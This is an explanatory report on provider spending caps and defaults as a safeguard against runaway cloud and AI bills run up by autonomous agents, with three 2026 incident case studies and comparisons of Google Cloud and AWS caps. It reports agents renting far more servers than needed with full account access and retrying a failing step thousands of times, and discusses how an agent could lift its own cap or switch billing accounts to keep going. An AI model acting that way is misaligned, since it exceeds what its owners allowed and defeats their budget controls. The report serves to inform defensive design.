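# Infrastructure provider defaults as a safety layer for autonomous agents

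## What provider defaults are and why agents raise the question

A default is the setting that applies when a customer chooses nothing. Companies that sell cloud computing, payment services or access to software over the internet (here called providers) have many defaults, including how much a new account may spend and what happens when a bill passes a threshold. Until recently, a person usually decided what to buy from these companies. Customers now hand part of that work to AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions, such as renting servers or buying services, with little human involvement. When an agent makes a mistake, the provider's settings may be the last safeguard against a large bill. This raises the question of whether providers should turn on protective settings by default.

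### How pay-per-use billing works

Many online services bill the way an electricity company does, measuring usage and charging for it afterwards. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, rents out servers by the time they run. Companies that offer language models charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word.

Programs usually order these services through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request work from another. The program sends an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account, and the provider bills that account for the request without anyone confirming the purchase. Cloud credentials work similarly but often allow more actions. Depending on their permissions, the holder can start servers and create or delete databases.

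A provider cannot tell from a valid key who is using it, so a thief can spend as freely as the owner. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that criminals with stolen access to language models have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. In some cases, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). Customers can reduce this risk with a scoped credential, which is a key or token limited to specified actions, amounts or periods, but someone has to set it up.

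The same is true of spending limits. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, observes that each metered service a business uses has no ceiling unless the business built one, and that most businesses have built only an alert. An alert warns that spending has reached a threshold, but the service continues. If the email arrives at midnight on a Saturday, charges accumulate until somebody reads it on Monday. With a hard cap, the provider stops the service when spending reaches the limit. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, customers choose either "Alerts only" or "Spend cap enforcement" when they create a budget, and have no cap if they never create one.

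Defaults determine whether a limit exists and what happens when spending reaches it. According to Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents, users can cap the money, tokens or working time a run uses, but a run has no cap unless the user sets one. Cloudflare's gateway, which passes a company's requests on to AI models, blocks further requests by default once spending reaches a limit, but the customer can have it switch to a fallback model instead.

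### Three families of default

A **hard cap** limits the total a customer can spend in a period, whether the spending comes from a software bug, a stolen key or a sudden rush of business. Applying the same limit to every cause makes the cap simple and dependable, but it is also why some businesses do not want one.

An **anomaly hold** is a pause the provider imposes when activity departs from the customer's usual pattern. It limits how long unusual activity can run but doesn't cap total spending. A company that spends $10,000 every month would not be paused, while one that normally spends $15 and suddenly spends $500 in an hour would be. The provider needs a history of the customer's activity and a rule for what counts as abnormal. A stricter rule catches more runaway spending but also interrupts more honest customers.

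A **new-account limit** is a low cap on what a recently opened account may use or spend, which the provider raises as the account builds a record. It provides protection while an anomaly hold has little account history to use for comparison. It also limits how much credit the provider extends to a customer it doesn't know.

Providers often set limits of this last kind as quotas. A quota caps the amount or rate of a resource an account may use, regardless of cost, such as twenty servers at once or a thousand requests a minute. Any of these settings can also be an agent-aware default, meaning one designed for accounts, credentials or payments that an agent will use. For example, a provider might leave a company's main account uncapped but put a $50 monthly cap on any key the company creates for an agent.

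### What agents change

People ran up surprising cloud bills long before agents existed, but agents can do it much faster. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from Google's security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent encountered a corrupted record and kept trying to fix it. No attacker was involved, but the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, or more than four a second, and spent about $50,000.

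The cost of a run is also impossible to know before it starts, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, because an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) suggests that users may underestimate costs as they accumulate, but its evidence is anecdotal. In one story, a student accidentally used up an entire course's token budget.

It is unclear how common such accidents are. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents spending more than their users intended, from the public bug reports of 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Retry loops, in which a program repeats a failing step, were the largest group in the wider catalogue. Khan selected projects partly because their users had reported cost problems, so the collection shows that the failure recurs in independently built software, but not how often. The most expensive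 confirmed case cost about $2,150, far less than the figures that make headlines.

An agent may not notice that it is unlikely to finish a task within its budget. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five leading agents in four environments, asking them at each step to predict a range for the budget they still needed and to warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently over-optimistic and kept using up their budget on tasks that were likely to fail. Stopping early would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. Training improved the agents' behaviour, so this weakness may shrink in later models.

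Human supervision of agents is also declining. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users to approve many individual actions. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of these requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default on most of its plans, and some of its customers leave agents working overnight. These are a company's tests of its own product, but it is believable that users approve requests reflexively. The check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and an agent that makes thousands of ordinary paid calls might do none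 of those things.

Reported amounts of unwatched spending vary widely. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive whose agent spent about $1,000 over one weekend before its owner noticed. In Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls*, a co-founder of the data company Databricks says some companies have accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars in a month. Databricks was launching a product to prevent such spending, which is a reason to treat the claim with some care.

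Finally, the user may not know which paid services the agent has chosen. Amplifying, which studies the choices coding agents make, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. When told to "add a database", the agent picks a product, installs it and configures the connection. The choice is also hard to guess. Enterprise DNA describes a test by the company Armature across roughly 17,000 coding sessions, in which three agents given the same task chose different vendors more than half the time. A user who does not know that a service is in use will not look for its billing settings, so the provider's defaults stay in place.

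### A simple model of the bill

A hard cap does not guarantee that the bill stops at the cap. The provider needs time to register the spending and more time to act on it, and the agent may keep spending throughout. A short formula captures this:

Bill ≈ B + r(m + a)

- B is the cap, in dollars.
- r is the spending rate, in dollars per hour.
- m is the metering delay: the time between using a service and the provider's system registering its cost.
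- a is the reaction time: how long it takes to stop the service once the system has registered that spending has reached the cap.

Suppose true spending reaches B, the provider's system registers this m hours later, and the service stops a hours after that. If spending continues at a steady rate r until the service stops, the overshoot is r(m + a), and the bill should come to at most B + r(m + a). This limit is approximate. At Google Cloud, for example, requests already under way when the cap takes effect run to completion, and charges for stored data continue.

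The numbers in this example are invented to show which terms matter. The threshold is $100 and the metering delay is two hours. With only an alert, somebody has to wake up and act, so a is eight hours. With a hard cap, the provider stops the service at once, so a is zero. The quota in the last row limits spending to $50 an hour.

| Protection | Bill at $10 an hour | Bill at $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
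| Alert at $100 | $200 | $10,100 |
| Hard cap at $100 | $120 | $2,100 |
| Hard cap at $100 plus quota | $120 | $200 |

The alert is tolerable at the slow rate but nearly useless at the fast rate, where even the hard cap allows 21 times the intended spending. Halving the cap to $50 would save only $50 of the $2,100, while cutting the metering delay from two hours to three minutes would reduce the bill to $150. A quota also shrinks the overshoot, however slow the billing system is, because it limits r.

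Delays vary widely in practice. The course page *Cost Alerting & Budgets* (2026) estimates that a budget written into the agent's own program acts instantly and a provider's cap acts within minutes, while a cloud budget alert takes hours to arrive and doesn't stop the spending. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. In one of its cases, an agent told to scan a hobbyist network called DN42 ran up $6,531.30, and its operator found out a day later from a card charge. AWS guidance recommends throttling for sustained heavy use and cutoffs for individual runaway sessions. Throttling lowers the permitted rate of use as spending nears a daily budget, which in the formula means reducing r before spending reaches B.

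### The main positions

In October 2026, the software developer Simon Willison argued that hard budget caps should be on by default, with a prominent checkbox for customers who prefer to remove the cap and accept responsibility for later charges (Willison, 2026, *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). He was proposing a product feature, not a law. AWS and Google Cloud were introducing caps at the time, but customers have to set those up themselves.

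Others put continuity of service first and want caps to be optional. If a cap takes a business's website down in its busiest hour, the business may lose customers and more money than the cap saves. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, but offers no data. Cloudflare's fallback model is one attempt at a compromise, since work continues at lower cost after the limit is reached.

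Others say customers should restrict the agent's credentials themselves. InfoQ quotes Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, who recommends blocking expensive types of server in advance because an agent that can start only small machines "caps its own damage". Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect, wants minimal permissions and a kill switch to be "standard from day one".

The remaining position is that legislators or regulators should require strict defaults, as they have for some mobile phone charges. Providers may have little reason to adopt them voluntarily, because they earn money from unintended usage when the customer pays for it. However, a fixed legal rule could suit small customers and hamper large ones.

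Much of the disagreement depends on who the typical customer is. Schmidt's advice suits a team with someone who understands cloud permissions, but it does little for a beginner whose agent chose the provider. The measures can also work together technically. Khan notes that the customer's own code cannot bypass a cap on the provider's servers, whereas a limit inside the agent's software can fail if a programmer writes it badly. But a single provider's cap cannot limit an agent's total spending across several providers.

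### Why banking and mobile telephony are relevant

Two older markets, bank overdrafts and mobile phone service, provide evidence on how customers respond to protective defaults. Banks charge customers who spend more than their account holds, and mobile operators charge for calls and data beyond an allowance or abroad. In both markets, the company tracks the running total, but customers can easily miss it when they incur the charge. Which customers automatically receive an alert or a cap has also changed in both markets, so researchers could compare what customers paid.

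When protection fails, the result is what telephone regulators call bill shock, an unexpectedly high bill for usage the customer did not notice or foresee. Cloud customers experience it too. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's developer forum, a hobbyist describes a bill of £11,550 for further training of an AI model. No agent was involved, and the charges continued after the free credits ran out.

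The comparison is weaker in two respects. An agent can spend faster than a person with a phone, so delays that were harmless on a phone bill may be expensive with an agent. Losing its servers may also leave a company unable to serve its customers, which is more serious than a phone user losing data service for an evening. Evidence from banks and phone companies is therefore more useful for judging whether people keep default settings, and what they save, than for estimating the harm of cutting off a business.

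## Three runaway bills reported in 2026

Three runaway bills reported in 2026 had different causes. An agent scanning a hobbyist network rented far more computing power than it needed, thieves ran AI models on a small agency's AWS account, and an accounting agent kept retrying a step that could not succeed. The bills ranged from $6,531 to about $50,000.

### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network whose members practise running the routing and naming systems that the internet depends on. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), Lan Tian recounts that an agent posted a message there on 9 May asking the administrators to register it. Its user wanted an index of the network, and the agent had about a week before the AWS key its user had supplied expired. Members told it to read the registration guide. Many of them don't object to scans, but DN42's policies ask people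 to announce them beforehand, let others opt out and send requests at a reasonable rate.

InfoQ reported that the key gave the agent full access to the user's AWS account. The agent decided to scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare, and rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. It had written the setup into a template, a file listing what AWS should build, and then applied the template repeatedly, so AWS built duplicates. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

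Some DN42 members also tried to raise the bill. Lan Tian describes them misleading the agent and wasting its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. The cost may therefore reflect sabotage as well as the agent's poor judgement.

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, having learned of the cost when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. InfoQ reports that the operator concluded "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

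### The stolen agency keys

The $14,000 bill resulted from theft, and nothing in the published account suggests that an agent caused it. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, reusing access keys it already had. Attackers extracted those keys from one of its servers and ran up the bill in a single day by using Anthropic's Claude models on the account. As with DN42, the customer found out from the card charge. InfoQ, which takes the story from the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, doesn't say who finally paid.

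Two defaults made the theft more expensive. The keys carried full access to Bedrock, although the chatbot needed only Claude Haiku and was expected to cost under $100. In 2025, AWS had also removed the setting for enabling models individually, so every model was available by default. The old setting might have confined the thieves to Haiku, unless the keys' broad permissions also let them enable other models.

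A buyer can use stolen access to an AI model immediately, whereas someone who steals cloud access to mine cryptocurrency has to set up servers and avoid detection for days. In *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Muncaster (2026) describes a resale market in which intermediaries called "LLM Mixers" pool stolen access and sell it on. Mandiant saw charges at some organisations reach $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

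### The accounting agent

The third case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill's fuller retelling are both based on that report, so neither is independent confirmation.

In Churchill's account, an unnamed global financial-services company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and write to the company's billing databases. When it reached a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which cost roughly $3.30 each, or about $50,000 in all. It also disrupted live transactions. Churchill does not say how the company noticed or whether it paid in full.

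### What a $100 cap would have saved

The formula B + r(m + a) gives a rough answer, assuming steady spending throughout each incident. As in the earlier hard-cap example, B is $100 and a is zero.

The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, so r is about $272 an hour. With a ten-minute metering delay, the overshoot is one-sixth of $272, or about $45, and the bill comes to about $145. With a 24-hour delay, the formula gives $6,631, which is more than the actual bill. The operator would have shut the agent down before the cap took effect, so the cap would have saved nothing.

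The agency's $14,000 bill over a full day averages about $583 an hour. The table lists $50,000 an hour for the accounting agent, a slight underestimate because the calls took less than an hour.

| Incident | Actual bill | $100 cap, 24-hour delay | $100 cap, 1-hour delay | $100 cap, 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | $6,531 | $372 | $145 |
| Stolen agency keys | $14,000 | $14,000 | $683 | $197 |
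| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $8,433 |

A spending cap helps only if the metering delay is shorter than the incident. The accounting agent would have reached a $100 cap in about seven seconds, and even a ten-minute delay would have let it spend another $8,333. The provider would have had to register the spending within seven more seconds to keep the bill under $200. Churchill instead recommends a check before each call, with limits on both total cost and the rate of calls. At the average price per call, an agent that stopped after 200 calls would have spent about $670.

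Spending was probably not steady. The DN42 agent kept duplicating its setup, so it may have spent slowly at first. If its hourly spending had climbed evenly from zero, it would have been spending only about $67 an hour when it reached the cap, and a ten-minute delay would have produced a bill of about $112. For the agency, assuming steady spending could make the estimate too low. If the thieves spent the whole $14,000 in four hours, they spent $3,500 an hour, and the same cap would have held the bill to about $683.

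A $100 cap would rarely have interfered with the agency's ordinary work, since it was about seven times the usual monthly bill. A global financial company would almost certainly raise or remove it. With a $5,000 cap and a ten-minute delay, the accounting agent would still have cost about $13,300.

### Who pays when there is no cap

AWS forgave about 71% of the DN42 bill, but customers cannot count on that. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that someone stole a key from three developers in Mexico in February and used it to run Google's Gemini models. The developers, who normally spent about $180 a month, said they had asked Google for relief and that it had not offered to adjust the charge.

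If refunds depended on fault, one would expect the opposite outcomes. The DN42 operator had given an agent full access to the account and got most of the money back, while the victims of a theft had received nothing when Maruccia wrote. Two cases involving different companies are weak evidence of either company's general practice, but they suggest that refunds are discretionary and therefore a poor substitute for a limit that both sides know in advance.

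Refunds also complicate the argument that providers profit from accidents. A provider that forgives a bill has already supplied the servers and electricity, so it shares in the loss and has some reason to prevent the next accident, even if it cares only about its own costs.

### Could existing controls have prevented this?

Schmidt argues that they could. He would forbid expensive types of server through service control policies, which are rules that block chosen actions across an organisation's AWS accounts. He would also set alerts on CloudTrail, the AWS log of account actions, for attempts to start a large server. Budgets and anomaly detection would be the final safeguard. InfoQ adds that each agent should have its own account, with temporary credentials and access only to the models it needs. In its view, tools that AWS customers already had could have stopped both incidents.

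Monitoring an agent's actions can catch runaway spending sooner than monitoring its bill, because CloudTrail records the start of a server within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear in AWS billing data. If an alert had reached the DN42 operator five minutes after the first servers started, and the operator had needed another half an hour to shut everything down, the bill would have been about $160 at $272 an hour.

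But someone has to be awake to read the alert, and even a prompt response can be too slow. The same 35 minutes would have cost the financial company about $29,000. An automatic response helps only if it uses up-to-date billing data. In the discussion of Schmidt's post, one practitioner pointed out that AWS's automatic budget actions wait for its billing figures to refresh. A thief could keep spending for hours before then. At Claude's prices, that was long enough to run up the whole $14,000.

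Blocking actions in advance avoids the delay, though each incident needed a different block. A ban on large servers would have stopped the DN42 agent from renting the ones it chose. But the agent was already duplicating its setup and could still have started many small servers, so the operator would also have needed to limit their number. The ban would not have helped the agency, because the thieves rented no servers. Restricting the agency's keys to Haiku would have made the theft cheaper, and replacing permanent keys with temporary credentials might have prevented it. Read-only access would have protected live transactions from the accounting agent, but the bill came from calls the agent had permission to make, so it also needed a limit on the number of calls.

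One reply to Schmidt is that these customers had not set up the controls. An agency that pays $15 a month is unlikely to employ someone who can write a service control policy. Large companies have gaps too. In a survey reported in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), 21% of enterprises could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time.

Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an AI consultant, Jesse Davies, who used a separate key for each project, separate billing accounts, two-factor authentication and audit logs. An attacker still found a forgotten key in a project Davies had published and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill exceeded both his own budget and a $1,400 spending cap.

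METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems, had a similar lapse. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that in March attackers took one of METR's API keys from a server that a researcher had left publicly accessible. They used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no card charge for METR to notice.

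Schmidt's controls and provider defaults are compatible. A provider could issue agent credentials that allow only small servers, only a few at a time, and only the models the customer has selected. Customers who needed more would change the settings, as they do now, and those who did nothing would be protected. However, the provider would have to choose these limits without knowing the customer's work, whereas Schmidt's approach leaves the choice to someone who knows it. But a provider that sets no limit is also choosing for the customer, as AWS did for the agency when it enabled every Bedrock model.

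### How common such bills are

We can't tell from these anecdotes how common runaway bills are. The DN42 story spread partly because it was funny, and Schmidt and Mandiant both advise companies on preventing such incidents. A company that quietly pays an embarrassing bill leaves no public record, and neither do agents that finish their work within budget.

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) come closest to a count in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera. They started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026, used an AI model to clean and group them, and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems without an attacker.

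The study's text lists 19 cases of financial harm, but its chart shows only 10. The text's categories add up to the stated total of 137 cases of real-world damage, so 19 is probably the intended figure. These cases include trading agents that lost money as well as runaway bills. Deleted data and code were more common, with 65 cases. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours public and dramatic incidents, which could distort these proportions as well as the totals.

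They also found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise that they attribute to companies letting coding agents work unattended. That explanation is plausible, but more agents in use and greater public interest in their failures could also have raised the count. Nobody can convert the count into a rate without knowing how many agents were running.

Surveys include companies that never publicise their bills, but their questions are broader. Hale (2026) reports in *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills* that 82% of businesses had faced an unexpected or unplanned AI bill. That figure includes spending without agents and may include invoices only slightly higher than planned. Plumb's 21% measures how many companies are exposed to a runaway agent, not how many have had one.

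How strict a default should be depends partly on the accident rate, which is missing. A $100 cap with a ten-minute delay would have saved the DN42 operator about $6,390 before any refund. If one account in 1,000 had such an accident each year, the cap would save an average of $6.39 per account a year. At one in 100,000, it would save about six cents, and a few needless interruptions to paying customers could easily outweigh that. Providers are best placed to narrow the range because they can see their customers' spending and refund requests.

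## Spending caps at Google Cloud and AWS

Google Cloud and AWS began offering optional hard spending caps in 2026. Google's caps act quickly but cover only a few services. AWS's caps cover a whole project, and AWS may absorb charges above the cap, but it has released them to only a limited number of customers.

### How Google's spend caps work

Google Cloud customers who wanted a hard cap used to build their own. The usual method, which Aleinikov (2026) describes in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, was a small program that disconnected a project from its billing account when a budget notification arrived. This shut down everything in the project, including databases and storage, and the notification could be based on billing data that was hours old.

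Google replaced this method in stages. Developers could first cap their monthly Gemini API spending on 16 March, through Google's AI Studio website, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). The three developers in Mexico whose key was stolen in February had no such option. In April, McMullin and Gupta (2026) announced a private trial of caps in Google Cloud itself. In July, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a public trial, along with early alerts for unusual AI spending. The caps were generally available by November.

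Google Cloud describes a process with five steps:

1. The customer chooses a project, a service and a monthly amount.
2. Google estimates the cost of usage at list price, ignoring discounts and credits.
3. Google emails the billing administrators and project owners when the estimate passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the amount.
4. Once the estimate exceeds 100%, Google pauses new requests to that service in that project. It completes requests already in progress and charges for them.
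5. The pause ends at the start of the next month, or earlier if somebody with permission lifts the cap.

The second step makes the caps act faster. Actual costs usually take up to a day to appear in Google's billing reports, and sometimes longer, but Nambi says caps on AI services take effect within minutes. In the formula B + r(m + a), Google has reduced m by accepting a less accurate figure for spending. A customer with a 20% discount and a $100 cap would lose service after spending $80. A customer using free credits could lose service before owing anything.

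Google says that services without a fast estimate follow the normal reporting delay, so a customer should check whether a service has one before relying on a cap to take effect within minutes.

The emails are more useful when spending grows slowly. A business that spends steadily and reaches its cap at the end of a 30-day month would get the 50% notice on day 15 and the 80% notice on day 24. A customer spending at the DN42 agent's average of $272 an hour would reach a $100 cap 11 minutes after the 50% notice. Customers cannot change these thresholds or choose who receives the emails.

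During the public trial, the pause lasted until somebody lifted it. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists a monthly reset among the changes in November. The reset means customers don't have to remember to lift the pause, but it also lets a thief or a broken agent spend up to the cap again from the first of the month if nobody has dealt with the cause.

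If a customer lifts a cap by hand, it will not take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. Someone who lifts a $100 cap on the fifth and changes nothing else has no cap for the next three and a half weeks.

### What Google's caps leave out

Google's documentation lists four services eligible for spending caps: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The first two provide AI models and tools for building agents, and the other two run customers' code on demand. Aleinikov counts six, adding two products from Firebase, Google's service for app developers. Neither list includes ordinary rented servers, databases or network traffic, so the caps don't cover them.

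The caps would not have stopped an agent that made the DN42 agent's choices on Google Cloud, because it would have spent the money on servers and traffic, which the caps don't cover. A cap could have stopped the theft of Gemini access. Google has started by capping the services where AI spending is most direct, but an agent with broad permissions can spend money on many others.

Each cap also covers only one service in one project. A company with three projects that each use all four services needs twelve caps. If it sets each at $100, the caps together allow up to $1,200 a month, plus any overshoot. The company needs another cap whenever someone starts using one of the services in a new project. Customers who buy through a reseller cannot use the caps.

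During a pause, Google still bills for stored data and other resources that exist whether or not anyone uses them. It also still charges fees the customer has agreed to in advance, so a customer can be paying for capacity it cannot use until somebody lifts the cap.

### How AWS's spend limits work

AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September 2026. Each limit applies to a project, which AWS defines as an AWS account plus the settings for sharing it with collaborators. Reaching the limit stops the whole project, so it would also stop rented servers like those in the DN42 case. A customer can set limits on up to ten projects.

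The customer accepts AWS's recommended spending limit or enters another. The limit must be at least $20 or a conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. AWS bases the estimate on spending so far that month, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. It explains that reaching a limit is disruptive, and that the minimum makes this unlikely to happen through normal variation in usage.

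This is a sensible protection against caps that people set too low, but it can also prevent them from setting a low cap after an accident. AWS says that if the previous month's activity was high, that amount becomes the minimum limit. The agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month could have set a $20 limit before thieves used its keys. The agency had the most reason to want a low limit in the month after the theft, but read literally, the rule would have required one of about $14,000.

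AWS notifies customers at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and when the project is on track to reach it within ten days. Customers can also turn on three earlier controls:

- **Stop new resources:** about seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS blocks new launches. Existing resources keep running, but an application that adds servers automatically when it gets busy can no longer do so.
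- **Pause idle resources:** about five days before, AWS pauses servers, databases and AI model endpoints that have done little or nothing for two weeks.
- **Pause top cost drivers:** about four days before, AWS stops or removes the active resources that cost the most.

These controls suit a bill that rises over weeks, but at its average rate of spending, the DN42 agent would have passed a $100 limit in 22 minutes. AWS suggests that the last control might help with a runaway function or an unexpected spike in model use. That would depend on how quickly its forecast detects the spike.

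If a project reaches its spending limit, AWS pauses it, stops all its resources and preserves its data. The owner can reactivate the project by raising the limit, but may have to restart some resources by hand. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

It is less clear whether a paused project restarts by itself. The announcement Willison quotes says the project is paused "for that month", which suggests it resumes the next month. But the documentation mentions only raising the limit as a way to restart it, and a 90-day deletion rule would make little sense if every pause ended within a month. Until AWS clarifies this, owners who want to keep their data are safer raising the limit than waiting for the next month.

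### Who pays for the overshoot

Google warns that enforcement is not instant and that it bills any excess as usual, and it recommends setting the cap slightly below the customer's real limit. Aleinikov suggests 80–90% of the amount that would hurt. That margin is enough for slow spending, but an agent spending $1,000 an hour would use up the $10 between a $90 cap and a $100 limit in 36 seconds.

AWS appears to make a stronger commitment. It calls the limit "the most you'll pay per month" for a project and a ceiling on the project's costs before tax. The minimum new limit for reactivating a paused project is the month's spending so far "plus any usage that was not charged", which suggests that AWS does not charge for everything.

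Suppose a project has a $100 limit and uses $120 of services before the provider stops it. Google would bill $120. On the most natural reading of its documentation, AWS would bill $100 and record $20 of uncharged usage, though it never explicitly says that it absorbs overshoot. To restart the project on AWS that month, the owner would have to set a limit of at least $120. AWS does not say whether it would then collect the $20.

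Who pays for charges above the cap could matter more than how quickly the cap takes effect. With a 24-hour metering delay, a $100 cap would have saved the DN42 operator nothing if the customer had to pay the overshoot. If AWS absorbed it, the operator would have paid $100 before tax and AWS would have covered the remaining $6,431, however slow the billing system was.

AWS may well enforce its spend limits only after a long delay. The limits are a type of budget in AWS Budgets, an older tool, and Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* notes that Budgets data updates up to three times a day. If spend limits rely on the same data and updates are eight hours apart, the DN42 agent could have spent nearly $2,200 between updates. AWS has not published an enforcement time comparable to Google's "within minutes".

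A provider that pays for spending beyond the cap has a direct reason to shorten the billing delay, which only the provider can do. But covering that spending also invites abuse. Somebody could set a $20 limit, use the largest servers available for several hours before the charges register, and abandon the project. To offer new customers a true ceiling, a provider would also need to give them quotas or low limits, so that nobody can use much before the cap takes effect.

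### Who sets a cap and who can lift it

Both companies' spending caps are off by default. At AWS, a project on the paid plan "can also have" a limit, and the owner has to set it. The three earlier controls are also optional.

AWS could fairly easily turn its optional spending limit into the kind of default Willison wants. It already calculates a recommended limit for each project and mentions the feature when customers upgrade to a paid plan. It could preselect the recommended amount without any new billing technology.

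An agent should not be able to raise or remove its spending cap, whoever sets it. An agent that reaches a cap receives errors, and if its credentials allow it to change the cap, it could do so to continue the task. *BAGEN* found that the agents it tested were consistently over-optimistic about finishing within their budgets, so an agent's judgement that a little more money will be enough is a poor reason to provide it. If a key can remove the cap, anyone who steals the key can remove it too.

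Google has a separate permission for configuring spend caps, so a company can let an agent use the Gemini API and read the company's budgets without letting the agent lift a cap. An agent without that permission can still get around a cap if it can move the project to another billing account, which deletes the project's caps and lifts any pause, or create a new project that has no cap.

At AWS, everyone with access to a project can see its spend limit, but only project owners can change it. An owner can remove the limit at any time, with immediate effect. An agent should therefore work as a collaborator with narrow permissions, never as an owner. This matters in practice because AWS publishes ready-made instructions that help AI coding assistants manage AWS accounts. An owner who asks an assistant to tidy up an account may not consider that it can also change the spend limit.

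### Caps at other services

A provider can avoid most of the metering delay by checking the budget before it accepts a request. AWS announced one such system, Amazon Bedrock Gateway, on 1 December. Administrators choose which models each user or group can use and set a spending limit in dollars. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) gives the example of a research team with a higher limit than the accounting department.

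According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), the gateway stops requests before they reach a model once a user, group or role has hit its spending limit. A role is a set of permissions that a program can use, so a company can give each agent its own role and budget. AWS logs every change to a limit, and each response includes the remaining budget. The gateway is still in a restricted trial.

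If the accounting agent's calls had gone through a gateway like this, a $100 limit would have stopped it after about 30 calls at $3.30 each, assuming the gateway could record the cost of each call before the next one arrived. If it couldn't, a few more calls would have got through, because the agent was making more than four a second. The overshoot would have been tens of dollars, compared with more than $8,000 under a cap with a ten-minute delay.

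An advance cost check works best when the provider knows the price of a job before it starts. AWS describes how a student who requests far too many repetitions of an experiment on Amazon Braket, its quantum computing service, gets a rejection and an explanation of the cost before the experiment can run. The price of an agent's next request to a language model is harder to know beforehand because it depends partly on how much text the model produces.

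PPC Land reports that OpenAI offered spending caps long before Google did. Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026), a guide for developers, covers caps and alerts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests a separate project for each client. Heaton points out that many AI providers allow a simpler method. Customers buy credit in advance and turn off automatic top-up, and the service stops when the credit runs out.

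The table compares the products for which the details are clearest.

| Product | What one cap covers | Who turns it on | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend caps | One service in one project | Customer | New requests pause; customer pays overshoot |
| Gemini API caps in AI Studio | One project's use of the Gemini API | Customer | Gemini API requests stop across the project |
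| AWS spend limits | One project | Project owner | The whole project pauses; AWS may absorb overshoot |
| Amazon Bedrock Gateway | Model use by one user, group or role | Administrator | Requests stop before they reach a model |
| Amazon Braket spending limits | Quantum computing tasks | Customer | AWS rejects the task before it runs |
| Cloudflare's AI gateway | Model requests sent through the gateway | Customer | Requests stop, unless the customer has chosen a fallback model |

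Cloudflare's gateway comes closest to a protective default, since blocking is its standard response, but the customer still has to set a limit first.

### The case for keeping services running

A cap can cost a business far more than it saves. Suppose an online shop earns $5,000 an hour in profit on its busiest night and spends $50 an hour on cloud services. It reaches its cap at midnight, somebody lifts the cap at 8 a.m., and the service takes another hour to recover, which Google warns is possible. Over those nine hours, the shop avoids $450 in charges but loses $45,000 in profit. If preventing a runaway bill saves $14,000, the cap would have to prevent more than three such bills to make up for one false alarm like this.

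False alarms are also likely to come at the worst time, such as during a successful product launch. Pay-per-use costs rise as customers arrive, and a system that measures only spending can't easily distinguish that rise from one caused by a runaway program.

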